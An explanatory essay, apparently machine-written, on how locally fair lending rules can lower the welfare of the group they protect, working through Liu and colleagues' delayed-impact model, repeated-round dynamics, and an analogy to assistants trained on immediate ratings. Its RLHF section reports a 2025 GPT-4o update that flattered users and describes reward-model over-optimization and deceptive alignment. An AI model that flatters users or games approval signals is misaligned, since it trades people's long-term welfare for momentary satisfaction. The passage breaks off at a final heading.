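# Locally aligned decisions that harm the people they serve over time

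## When does a decision count as good now and harmful later?

A decision can meet every standard that applies when it is made and still leave the person it serves worse off a year later. Researchers have studied this most closely in fair machine learning, the field that tries to make automated decisions about loans, jobs or university places treat social groups equitably. They use the term *delayed impact* for the change a decision causes in a person's or group's situation after the decision has been judged. A similar concern has since arisen about AI assistants, which developers tune partly on people's reactions to single answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that this practice treats what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. Whether assistants harm people this way is an empirical question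 that the results on lending do not settle.

### A loan and an exercise

Suppose a bank lends to an applicant with a low credit score, a measure of how likely someone is to repay. The applicant gets the money they wanted, and the bank's lending rule passes its fairness test. A year later the borrower stops paying, which lowers their score and makes the next loan harder to get. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) simulated such cases in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, using American credit data from 2003. Scores in the data run from 300 to 850, and in the simulation a repayment adds 75 points while a default subtracts 150. With those figures, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below two in three. Both point changes are modelling assumptions, but a default plausibly lowers a score by more than a repayment raises it.

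In the other case, a student learning to program pastes an exercise into an assistant and asks for the solution. The student receives correct code within seconds and gives the answer a thumbs-up. But the exercise was meant to make the student practise, and the student has not practised. Denton and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which instant completion of a task can displace the effort people need to learn or keep a skill.

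Some people lose nothing when an assistant writes code for them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who needs a script for work may not want to learn how to write one. A person who has said they want to improve is less likely to endorse that reliance, even if the request, the code and the thumbs-up are identical.

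In both cases, people judge a decision *a* when it is made by a *local criterion*, which is the fairness test for the bank and the student's rating for the assistant. The decision also changes the person's *state* from *s* to *s′*. The state is whatever in the person affects later outcomes, such as a credit score, a skill or a habit, so the person's later welfare depends on *s′*. Long-term harm is possible whenever the decision that scores best on the local criterion is not the one that leads to the best *s′*.

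Whether a decision counts as good or harmful depends on the *horizon*, which is how far into the future one counts the consequences. Within a week, the loan and the code both look helpful. The credit data recorded a default when someone fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months, so a six-month horizon would miss many defaults. A very long horizon is also difficult to use. Liu and colleagues model only a single round of lending, partly because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more to borrowers than the bank's decision does.

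Judging whether a decision causes harm later also requires saying what counts as doing well. A credit score captures only part of how a borrower is doing, since a loan that ends in default may have paid for an operation. *Long-term welfare* means how well a person's life goes over the chosen horizon, on a stated account of what makes it go well. Denton and colleagues ask for that account to be explicit, along with whose welfare it covers, because standards of well-being differ between cultures and what people want now can conflict with what others think is good for them. "Worse off" also needs a point of comparison. The student may know more programming in June than in May, but less than they would have known after doing the exercise unaided.

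### Two fairness criteria

The lending research focuses on two local criteria. *Demographic parity* requires an institution to select two groups at the same rate. *Fairness*, part of Google's teaching material on machine learning, gives an example in which 80 majority and 20 minority applicants compete for 20 university places. Admitting 16 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 gives both groups a 20% admission rate. The criterion ignores qualifications. In this pool, 35 majority and 15 minority applicants are qualified, so even if every place goes to a qualified person, 46% of the qualified majority applicants get in, compared with only 27% of the qualified minority applicants.

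*Equal opportunity* requires the same selection rate among the people in each group who would succeed. In Google's example, the university now admits 14 of the 35 qualified majority applicants and 6 of the 15 qualified minority applicants from the same pool, which is 40% of each. The overall admission rates then differ, at 17.5% for the majority and 30% for the minority. The university could equalize both rates, but to fill all 20 places from these applicants it would have to admit at least ten unqualified students.

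Liu and colleagues state the criteria for people with a score $x$. Let $\pi_A(x)$ be the share of group A with that score, $\tau_A(x)$ the probability that the institution selects such a person, and $\rho(x)$ the probability that the person succeeds, for instance by repaying. The same letters with a B describe the other group. Demographic parity is then

$$\sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\tau_A(x) = \sum_x \pi_B(x)\,\tau_B(x)$$

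and equal opportunity is

$$\frac{\sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\rho(x)\,\tau_A(x)}{\sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\rho(x)} = \frac{\sum_x \pi_B(x)\,\rho(x)\,\tau_B(x)}{\sum_x \pi_B(x)\,\rho(x)}$$

Equal opportunity includes a forecast, $\rho(x)$, but neither equation has a term for how success or failure then affects the person. Liu and colleagues proved that a bank can satisfy either equation exactly while the average score of the group it means to protect falls. They point out that university admissions have the same form, because how a student does at college affects what happens to them afterwards, and an admission rate doesn't measure that.

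### How ratings train an assistant

For an assistant, a common local criterion is *immediate approval*: a rating, preference or other sign of satisfaction that a person gives during a conversation or just after it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the best-known method for training assistants on this approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts with a language model that developers have already trained to answer questions rather than just continue a text.

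Developers first collect comparisons, in which people read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes these judgments, in their original form, as quick and largely detached from any later use of the answer.

The developers then train a reward model to predict the ratings. It assigns each answer a number, and training pushes the numbers of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' numbers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal numbers give 50%, and a one-point lead for answer 1 gives about 73%.

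In the third step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because without one, training can produce repetitive or nonsensical text that scores well.

Finally, the developers release the model and collect more ratings from its users, which they can use in the next round of training. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company also lists correctness, safety and conformity with its written rules of behaviour as part of what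 it rewards. Developers now do much of their training on problems whose answers a program can check.

The 2025 update is the best-known case of *sycophancy*, which Anthropic defines as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Lambert recounts an exchange in which the model called a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet "incredibly powerful".

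Sycophancy and delayed harm overlap, but each can occur without the other. The code the student received was accurate and contained no flattery, yet it may have reduced how much the student learned. A little undeserved praise for a birthday poem is sycophantic but probably has no later consequences.

### Goodhart's law and the effect of delay

Ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among ordinary answers, the ones that people rate highly are mostly the better ones. But selecting for the very highest rating also finds answers that score well for some other reason, and the harder the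 search, the more of these it finds. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well with the reward model but help nobody.

How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy's error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares mathematically how often the true goal and the error take extreme values. When extreme values of the goal are more common, optimizing the proxy remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization stops helping, and in the worst case it makes the expected result worse.

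Experiments show the same rise and fall. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation first improved performance on a trusted measure and then reduced it. Lambert describes an earlier test by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

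That check works because the second set of preferences already exists. Much of the ordinary Goodhart problem is similar, in that developers can find out the truth about an answer by paying for more raters or better-informed ones. They can't do this when the outcome is delayed. On the day a loan is made, the borrower has not yet repaid or defaulted, so even a careful reading of the application can't show which will happen. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* makes a similar point about assistants, that a one-off judgment can be incomplete or misleading when the consequences come later or become visible only once the person has acted on the answer. If Bai and colleagues had used ten reward models instead of two, all ten would still have relied on what people thought of an answer soon after reading it.

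A forecast can fill part of the gap. Banks have long records of who repaid at each score, and Liu and colleagues show that an institution with an accurate model of outcomes could directly aim to improve borrowers' later scores. Forecasts of a student's skills have less evidence behind them because, as Denton and colleagues note, people use assistants amid many other influences, and it is hard to trace a later change to one kind of answer.

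Delayed harm can also occur without Goodhart's law. A bank that applies a parity rule once, in good faith and without seeking loopholes, can still lower its borrowers' credit scores. Pressure on the proxy is an additional cause of harm.

### Mistakes, bystanders and intent

A decision counts as good now and harmful later if it eventually does harm but a competent judge, with all the information available at the time, would not have objected to it. This excludes cases where the assistant gives the student code that does not run, or a clerk misreads an applicant's income, because anyone who checks can see the fault at the time. The GPT-4o update was also at least partly a plain mistake. Its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it in a small trial liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released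 it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The judge's answer can also change over time, because a lender that keeps its rule after two years of default records has the information it lacked at the start.

Harm to third parties is also a separate matter. An assistant that helps someone write a fraudulent email may serve its user well while harming the recipient. Anthropic's document distinguishes the people on whose behalf Claude acts from others whose interests it should weigh, and this question concerns only the former. Harm needs a more careful definition when a decision serves a group, because the group's average can fall while most of its members gain. If six out of ten borrowers repay and four default, the average loss is 15 points by the simulation's figures, although six borrowers have gained.

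Delayed harm also does not require anyone to want it, as a predatory lender does when hoping to profit from the borrower's trouble. The lender's nearest counterpart in AI safety is *deceptive alignment*, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes as a model behaving as intended during training while keeping a different objective internally. The bank with the fairness test and the assistant that hands over correct code on request have no such hidden aim, and both can cause delayed harm while doing exactly what their designers asked. Anthropic compares this kind of harm to that of media and applications built to hold people's attention, which can serve users' short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

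## How can a fairness rule lower the welfare of the group it protects?

A rule that makes a bank lend to two groups at the same rate can lead it to approve people in the protected group who will probably default. If enough of them do, the group's average credit score falls. Liu and colleagues used a single-round model of lending to work out when this happens under demographic parity and under equal opportunity.

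### What a loan is worth to each side

In the model, the value of a loan depends on the borrower's probability of repaying, $\rho(x)$, which rises with the credit score $x$. Suppose the bank earns $u_+$ from a repaid loan and $u_-$, a negative number, from a default. Its expected utility from lending to someone with score $x$ is

$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

The borrower's score changes by $c_+$ after repayment and by $c_-$, also negative, after a default, so the expected change is

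$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

A refused applicant's score stays where it is.

In an invented example, a bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. Repayment again adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default removes 150. For a borrower who repays with probability $\rho$, the bank's expected profit is $u = 5\rho - 4$ and the expected change in score is $\Delta = 225\rho - 150$. The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, and the borrower, as before, at two in three. Between those two points, a loan would on average raise the borrower's score and lose the bank money.

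Two groups apply. Group A, the disadvantaged one, has fewer people who are likely to repay.

| Probability of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Bank's expected gain | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 80% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | none | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 20% | −2.0 | −60 |

### The outcome curve

The change in group A's average score adds up the expected changes of everyone who gets a loan:

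$$\Delta\mu_A = \sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\tau_A(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

As before, $\pi_A(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, and $\tau_A(x)$ is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score. Liu and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of loans, the bank and the group both do best if the loans go to the people with the highest scores first. The share of the group that gets a loan is therefore enough to describe a sensible lending rule. The *outcome curve* plots $\Delta\mu_A$ against that share.

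For group A, the curve starts at zero and rises to 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points when the bank has lent to the safest 20%. Lending to the next 30% adds 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 points, so the curve peaks at 12.75 at a lending rate of 50%. Lending to each further 1% of the group lowers the curve by 0.6 points, so it returns to zero after another 12.75 ÷ 0.6 = 21.25%, at a lending rate of 71.25%. If the bank lends to everyone, the average falls by 17.25 points.

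The slope of the curve at any point is the expected score change of the next person in line. Because the bank lends to people with the highest scores first, each person's expected change is no larger than the previous person's, so the slope never rises. The curve is therefore concave, with a single peak or a flat top, and once it drops below zero it stays there. This requires only that a higher score never means a smaller expected gain from a loan.

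Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm on this curve. A policy causes *active harm* if it lowers the group's average score, so that $\Delta\mu_A$ is negative. It causes *relative harm* if it leaves the group worse off than the *unconstrained rule*, which a bank follows when it maximizes its own utility with no fairness requirement. In the example, the unconstrained rule lends to 20% of A. Any lower rate causes relative harm because it forgoes loans that would have helped. Rates between 20% and 53.75% are better for A than the unconstrained rule, and at 53.75% the curve has fallen back to 10.5, its value at 20%. Rates between 53.75% and 71.25% cause relative harm, because the average still rises but by less than under the unconstrained rule. Active harm begins above 71.25%.

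### Why the unconstrained rule does no active harm

A bank that cares only about profit lends wherever $u$ is positive, which here means only to people who repay with probability 0.9. It approves 20% of A and 80% of B. If A has 100 members, 20 borrow, of whom 18 repay and 2 default. Their scores rise by a total of 18 × 75 − 2 × 150 = 1,050 points, or 10.5 per member of A.

The average score could not have fallen under the unconstrained rule, because that rule makes only loans with a positive $\Delta(x)$. This follows from Liu and colleagues' assumption that any loan with positive expected value for the bank also has positive expected value for the borrower's score. With the formulas above, the assumption holds if the ratio of the bank's loss from a default to its profit from repayment exceeds the ratio of the borrower's score penalty to the borrower's score gain. In the example, those ratios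 are 4 and 2. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

Some lenders may not fit that description. If a lender charged enough interest to earn as much from a repaid loan as it lost on a default, it would break even at a repayment probability of 0.5. It would therefore lend to someone with a probability of 0.6, even though that person's score would fall by an expected 15 points. So the result does not show that profit-seeking lenders are harmless in general.

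The unconstrained rule does no active harm, but that does not make it fair. Group B's average rises by 0.8 × 52.5 = 42 points, four times as much as A's, so the gap between the groups widens by 31.5 points. Liu and colleagues explain that this growing gap is how the harm of denied opportunity appears in the model. The rule also refuses the 30% of A who would have gained a little from a loan. A fairness rule that extended lending to those people but no further would help group A.

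### How demographic parity leads to too many loans

Demographic parity fixes the relation between the two lending rates but leaves their level open. Lending to 20% of each group would satisfy it, and so would 50% or 80%. Meeting it usually means accepting lower scores from one group than from the other, which may face legal challenges. The bank chooses the most profitable common rate. Liu and colleagues proved that it will keep raising the rate as long as

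$$g_A\,u(x_A) + g_B\,u(x_B) > 0,$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' shares of the population and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the scores of the next person in line in each group.

Suppose A is 10% of the population. The bank's gain from raising the common rate is then as follows.

- Up to 20%, both groups supply good risks: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.50.
- From 20% to 50%, it loses a little on A: 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.40.
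- From 50% to 80%, it loses more on A: 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.25.
- Above 80%, it loses on both: 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.00.

The bank stops at 80%. The average change for group A is then 10.5 + 2.25 − 0.3 × 60 = −5.25, which is active harm. Out of 100 members, 51 borrow and repay, 29 borrow and default, and 20 get no loan. More people gain than lose, but Liu and colleagues study only the average and leave the spread of individual outcomes to later work.

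If A is 30% of the population instead, the step from 20% to 50% is still profitable, at 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.20, but the step from 50% to 80% is not, at 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.25. The bank therefore stops at 50%, which is the best possible rate for A, and the group's average rises by 12.75. A's larger share of the population changes the rule's effect on the group from harmful to ideal.

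The size of the group matters because the bank can equalize the rates by lending more to A or by lending less to B. When A is small, a few bad loans to its members cost less than giving up good loans to many members of B. In the example, the switch comes when A is 20% of the population, where $-2g_A + 0.5(1-g_A) = 0$. If A is more than half, the bank cuts B's rate to 20% and leaves A's unchanged, so A gains nothing. The general theorem is that if lending to A at B's unconstrained rate would lower A's average, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A's population share is below some threshold, so small minorities are the most exposed in this model.

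A weaker version of the rule can do better than the full one. Suppose the bank may lend to different shares of the two groups but pays a penalty proportional to the difference. With A at 10% of the population, each loan to the middle part of A costs the bank 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on the scale used above, and each loan to the riskiest part costs 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the penalty rate is between those two figures, the bank lends to exactly the 50% of A who benefit. If it is above 0.2, the bank lends to 80% of A, which causes active harm. Liu and colleagues proved that such soft constraints always give results between those of the unconstrained rule and the full constraint.

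### Equal opportunity can be better or worse

Equal opportunity compares the share of future repayers in each group who get a loan. Out of 100 people in each group, 18 + 21 + 20 = 59 would repay in group A and 72 + 8 = 80 would repay in group B. The unconstrained rule lends to 18 of the 59 in group A, or 30.5%, and 72 of the 80 in group B, or 90%.

Suppose again that A is 10% of the population. Under equal opportunity, the bank can keep all its good customers in B if it also lends to 90% of A's repayers, or 53.1 of every 100 members. The safer half of A includes 39 of them. The other 14.1 must come from people who repay with probability 0.4, so reaching them takes 14.1 ÷ 0.4 = 35.25 more loans. The bank then lends to 85.25% of A, and the average changes by 12.75 − 0.6 × 35.25 = −8.4 points, a larger loss than demographic parity causes here.

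The bank's other serious option is to lend to only 50% of A, which reaches 39 of the group's 59 repayers, or 66.1%, and to cut lending in B to 58.8% so that the same share of B's repayers get loans. This earns the bank 25.9 units per 100 people in the population, compared with 28.5 for the more generous policy. But if A is 15% of the population, stopping at 50% earns 24.2 and the more generous policy earns 22.7, so the bank prefers the stricter one. Under demographic parity, it would still lend to 80% of A at that population share.

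| A's share of the population | Demographic parity: lending rate in A | Change in A's average | Equal opportunity: lending rate in A | Change in A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | −5.25 | 85.25% | −8.4 |
| 15% | 80% | −5.25 | 50% | +12.75 |
| 30% | 50% | +12.75 | 50% | +12.75 |

Either rule can also leave A's average unchanged. If 71.25% of B were good risks instead of 80%, and A were 10% of the population, A's gains and losses would cancel exactly under demographic parity. With a different choice of B, they would cancel under equal opportunity.

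Liu and colleagues found no general ranking of demographic parity and equal opportunity. But equal opportunity is safer when the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that group A's is shifted downwards, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to every member of A who scores above the group's average would raise that average. Under these conditions, equal opportunity improves A's position whenever demographic parity does, and also in some cases where demographic parity causes active harm.

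Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend too little to the disadvantaged group. In one version of an example from the paper, 80% of A repay with probability 5/6 and the rest with probability 1/6, while 90% of B repay with probability 5/6 and the rest with probability 1/2. A bank that breaks even at a repayment probability of 2/3 lends only to the 5/6 applicants in each group. It reaches 95.2% of A's repayers and 93.8% of B's, because the people it refuses in A would rarely have repaid. By this measure the bank already favours A, the disadvantaged group. If the groups are equally large, the correction that costs the bank least is to turn away some good applicants from A, which lowers A's lending rate from 80% to 78.75%. Demographic parity never lowers the lending rate for a group that the unconstrained rule selects less often.

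### The harm comes from lending, not refusal

In Liu and colleagues' model, a fairness rule causes active harm by making a bank lend to too many people who are likely to default. A refusal changes nobody's score, so only loans can lower the group's average. Liu and colleagues write in their abridged version that an overly aggressive criterion "will give too many loans" to people who cannot repay them. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, correctly report that fairness constraints force the bank to lend to people it would otherwise have turned down because they were likely to default. Some later papers attribute the harm to exclusion instead. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, cite Liu and colleagues among others when they write that maximizing short-term fairness can reduce the welfare of disadvantaged groups by denying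 them opportunities. Denial causes only relative harm, and only at low lending rates, as when equal opportunity leads a bank to turn away good applicants.

Confusion about this question may come from differences between models. Palit and colleagues' simulator follows lending over many rounds, and a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. Because nobody in the simulator can lose wealth by getting a loan, a lending policy hurts a group mainly by excluding it.

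In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, refusal does the applicant no harm. They acknowledge that a declined application can lower a real credit score slightly, though much less than a default would. Refusal may do more harm in other ways, for instance to someone who needs the loan for a car to get to work. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that in medicine refusal can be the worse outcome, because a patient may deteriorate without treatment, while an ineffective treatment may do no harm.

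If each refusal in the example also lowers the applicant's score by 20 points, the unconstrained rule, which refuses 80% of A, changes the group's average by 10.5 − 16 = −5.5, so it now causes active harm too. Demographic parity at an 80% lending rate is still worse, at −5.25 − 4 = −9.25. But if a refusal lowers the score by more than 26.25 points, parity leaves A better off than the unconstrained rule. Liu and colleagues give a general version of the model that includes the effect of refusal. Their results carry over if a loan's advantage over a refusal grows with the score and the unconstrained rule still does no active harm.

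### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues ran the model on American credit data to see whether the harmful cases occur with realistic populations. The Federal Reserve had assembled the data for a study of credit scoring, using records of 301,536 anonymous people from the credit-reporting agency TransUnion. TransUnion drew the records in June 2003 and updated them in December 2004, so scores could be compared with later payment behaviour. Liu and colleagues used the data for the score distributions of Black and non-Hispanic white people and the repayment rate at each score. They set the population shares at 18% and 82%, and assumed the same changes of +75 and −150 points as in the example above.

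They then tried two kinds of bank. For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of the Black group. The unconstrained rule and equal opportunity did not, and they had similar effects on the group. For a bank that loses ten times as much, none of the three rules caused active harm. This bank breaks even only at a repayment probability of 10/11, or about 91%, so it lends to fewer people in the white group. Parity therefore requires a lower lending rate for the Black group.

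The simulation uses real data for its populations but assumes the consequences of lending. No bank applied these rules, and nobody followed the borrowers afterwards. The repayment rates measure whether people fell seriously behind on any of their accounts, which is not quite the same as whether they would repay one additional loan. The result also depends on the assumed penalty for default. In the invented example, the 51 repayments at an 80% lending rate add 3,825 points and the 29 defaults remove 4,350. If each default removed fewer than about 132 points instead of 150, demographic parity would no longer cause active harm in that example. The population shares are also a choice. Valdrighi and colleagues, who reuse the data, use 12% and 88%, the proportions among the Black and white people in the sample. In the model, giving the disadvantaged group a smaller share of the population can raise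 the rate at which a bank under parity lends to it, and never lowers that rate.

The simulation shows that active harm doesn't depend on contrived score distributions. The harm appeared with plausible figures for one bank but not for another, so the effect of a parity rule is hard to predict without knowing the lender's costs.

### When the scores themselves are wrong

So far the bank has known everyone's true chance of repaying. If it systematically underestimates group A, fairness rules look better. Liu and colleagues proved that a bank which underestimates A's scores lends to fewer people in the group than it would with correct scores, both under the unconstrained rule and under demographic parity. The same holds for equal opportunity with an additional condition on the errors. Lending under the unconstrained rule is then further below the group's best rate, so a fairness rule that increases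 lending can raise it further before harming the group.

Suppose the bank believes that 30% of A would repay with probability 0.7, but their true probability is 0.85. Each of them would gain an expected 41.25 points from a loan, and the bank would profit from lending to them, but it mistakenly refuses. With A at 10% of the population, demographic parity still leads the bank to lend to 80% of the group. A's average now rises by 10.5 + 0.3 × 41.25 − 0.3 × 60 = 4.875 points, instead of falling by 5.25. Demographic parity no longer causes active harm, but it still causes relative harm, because an unconstrained bank with the same mistaken belief would raise the average by 10.5.

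The 2003 data suggest that real scores err in the opposite direction. The Federal Reserve's report to Congress, in a passage quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), found that Black borrowers on average performed worse on their credit accounts than other borrowers with similar scores. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by using a separate repayment curve for each group, but noted that mismeasured scores could also explain the difference. If so, the scores overestimated the Black group's chance of repaying. A bank that relied on them would lend the group too much even without a fairness rule, and parity would increase the excess lending. The measurement-error result is therefore a good argument for fairness criteria only where there is separate evidence that scores underestimate a group.

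### Maximizing the outcome directly

If the aim is to raise the group's average score, the bank could target that directly instead of equalizing lending rates. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy that maximizes $\Delta\mu_A$ while keeping the bank's loss of profit below a fixed limit. Under this policy, the bank lends to the highest-scoring applicants in A first and stops at the peak of the outcome curve or when it reaches the limit on lost profit, whichever comes sooner.

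In the example, lending to 50% of A instead of 20% costs the bank 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 units per member of the group and raises A's average by 12.75. If A is 10% of the population, that cost is 4% of the bank's total profit. For half that cost, the bank could lend to 35% of A and raise the average by 11.6. Demographic parity, the fairness rule in this case, costs the bank 20% of its profit and lowers A's average by 5.25 points.

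The proposal has a different aim from the criteria it would replace. It takes no account of group B and may leave the groups with very different lending rates. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake, or thinks a group has a claim to an equal share of credit, will not accept a higher average score as a substitute.

It also relies on knowing $\Delta(x)$. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, support working backwards from the goal to a policy, but they observe that $\Delta(x)$ is difficult to construct in practice. A bank that underestimated the penalty for default would place the peak of the curve too far to the right and could cause the harm it was trying to avoid. Liu and colleagues leave open how well the method withstands such errors.

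Lenders may not find the right policy by themselves, even though a borrower who repays becomes a better customer. Valdrighi and colleagues studied this by having the same people apply again, with updated scores, to a bank using the same rule. They considered a form of fairness that gives weight to the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate. If accepting a borrower at the bank's break-even point makes that person cheaper to serve later, on average, than refusing would, then some policy with more weight on fairness would leave both the bank and the worse-off group at least as well off as a policy that ignores fairness, and one of them better off.

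The bank's later profit is still a poor guide to how borrowers are doing. Someone who repays comes back as a safer customer, while someone who defaults comes back with a lower score and is refused. If the bank also counts mistaken refusals against its results, it can gain from defaults, because someone who has just defaulted is easier to classify than someone near the break-even point. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore check the effect on borrowers separately. As in the example, their condition is that extra lending raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repaying is above the borrower's own break-even point, which is two in three with these figures.

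These results all measure welfare by a credit score, which leaves out whatever the loan paid for. Schwöbel and Remmers think that getting an opportunity usually benefits a person greatly, even though a loan they can't repay does harm. Liu and colleagues say that many of their results also hold if $\Delta\mu$ stands for some other change in well-being. The numbers would then be different, however, and lending to 80% of group A might be the right policy after all.

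Ben-Porat and colleagues develop this point into a separate explanation of how fairness rules can do immediate harm. Borrowers value a loan differently depending on what they need it for and where else they could get money. A regulator has to guess these values, and a rule that equalizes welfare according to a wrong guess can leave the disadvantaged group worse off. They also prove that the rule helps that group as long as the regulator and the population agree on which group is disadvantaged. Their proof assumes that a loan is on average worth having for everyone who might receive one, because they reason that a rational person would not otherwise apply. The people in group A who repay with probability 0.4 violate that assumption if the credit score is what they care about. They may be applying because the money matters more to them than the score, in which case the model overstates the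 harm, or because they overestimate their chance of repaying.

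## What happens when the decisions are repeated many times?

Repeating a lending rule can repair the harm it does in a single round or make it worse, depending mostly on how acceptance and refusal change people before they apply again. Liu and colleagues studied only one round. Later researchers studied repeated rounds, in which the same population returns and each round's decisions shape the next round's applicants. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the term *long-term fairness* for the aim of reaching fairness and maintaining it over time, rather than in isolated decisions.

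### How a group's qualification rate changes

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) tracks the share of each group that is qualified, which in lending means able to repay. The lender can't see who is qualified, only a score that tends to be higher among qualified people, and it accepts everyone above a threshold. In each round, it chooses the thresholds that maximize immediate profit, subject to any fairness constraint.

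People then respond to the decision. Let $T_{yd}$ be the probability that someone is qualified in the next round, where $y$ is 1 if they are qualified now and $d$ is 1 if the lender accepted them. If $\alpha_t$ is the group's qualification rate in round $t$, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = g_0\,(1-\alpha_t) + g_1\,\alpha_t.$$

Here $g_0$ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified, and $g_1$ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified. Both are averages of the $T$ values for accepted and refused people, so both depend on the threshold. An *equilibrium* is a qualification rate that stays the same from one round to the next.

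Suppose an unqualified person has a 10% chance of being qualified in the next round after a refusal and a 30% chance after an acceptance. For a qualified person, the chances are 70% and 90%. If the lender accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants, the overall chance of being qualified in the next round is $g_0$ = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 for an unqualified person and $g_1$ = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86 for a qualified person. A group that starts with 30% qualified has 35.6% in the next round and about 39.6% in the one after. It approaches 50%, where as many people gain qualification as lose it. A group that starts at 70% falls towards the same level.

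Now the lender lowers its threshold and accepts 90% of qualified and 40% of unqualified applicants. The equilibrium rises to 60%. But if acceptance and refusal swap effects, so that acceptance makes people less likely to be qualified later, the strict threshold still leads to 50% and the lenient one to only 44%.

An accepted person may gain resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or may see less reason to make an effort, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect. Suppose two groups differ only in how their members respond to decisions, and the same effect dominates for qualified and unqualified people alike. Demographic parity and equal opportunity then leave the same group behind, but they can change the gap in qualification rates. They can narrow it but never widen it if the leg-up effect dominates, and can widen it but never narrow it if lack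 of motivation dominates.

One possible explanation, based on the example, is that a profit-seeking lender requires a higher score from the group with fewer qualified members, because the same score is weaker evidence of qualification in that group. Either fairness rule lowers this requirement, and the extra acceptances then help or hurt the group depending on how people respond.

The effect of a fairness rule also depends on how scores differ between the groups. Suppose that acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, that both groups respond alike, and that unqualified people in one group tend to have lower scores than unqualified people in the other. If a good loan also earns enough compared with what a bad one loses, equal opportunity always narrows the gap between the groups, while demographic parity may reverse it. When equally qualified people in the two groups have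 different scores, either rule creates a gap between groups that would have ended up equal without one.

In the full model, the lender adjusts its thresholds as the groups change. Zhang and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium exists if the thresholds vary continuously with the qualification rates, and that there is exactly one if the decisions affect later qualification weakly enough. But the rates don't always settle at an equilibrium. In a simulation based on American data about reoffending, they kept oscillating in 29% of the settings tried for one type of response.

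Lending as Liu and colleagues model it fits neither condition, because a loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default. Zhang and colleagues warn that small changes can reverse the conclusions in such mixed cases. In their simulation with the 2003 credit data, they assume a leg-up for everyone, so a person who could not repay is at least as likely to become creditworthy after a loan as after a refusal. Demographic parity then generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, although it was the rule that caused the harm in Liu and colleagues' single-round simulation.

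Zhang and colleagues support their assumption with research on group lending, where training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. This points to a remedy outside the lending rule. Raising any of the four probabilities, for example by helping refused applicants prepare for another attempt, always raises the equilibrium. Changing thresholds alone can't always make two groups equal. In the leg-up example, refusing everyone leads to a rate of 25% and accepting everyone leads to 75%, so no threshold could bring that group up to the level of one whose range starts at 80%.

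### When refusal pulls a group down

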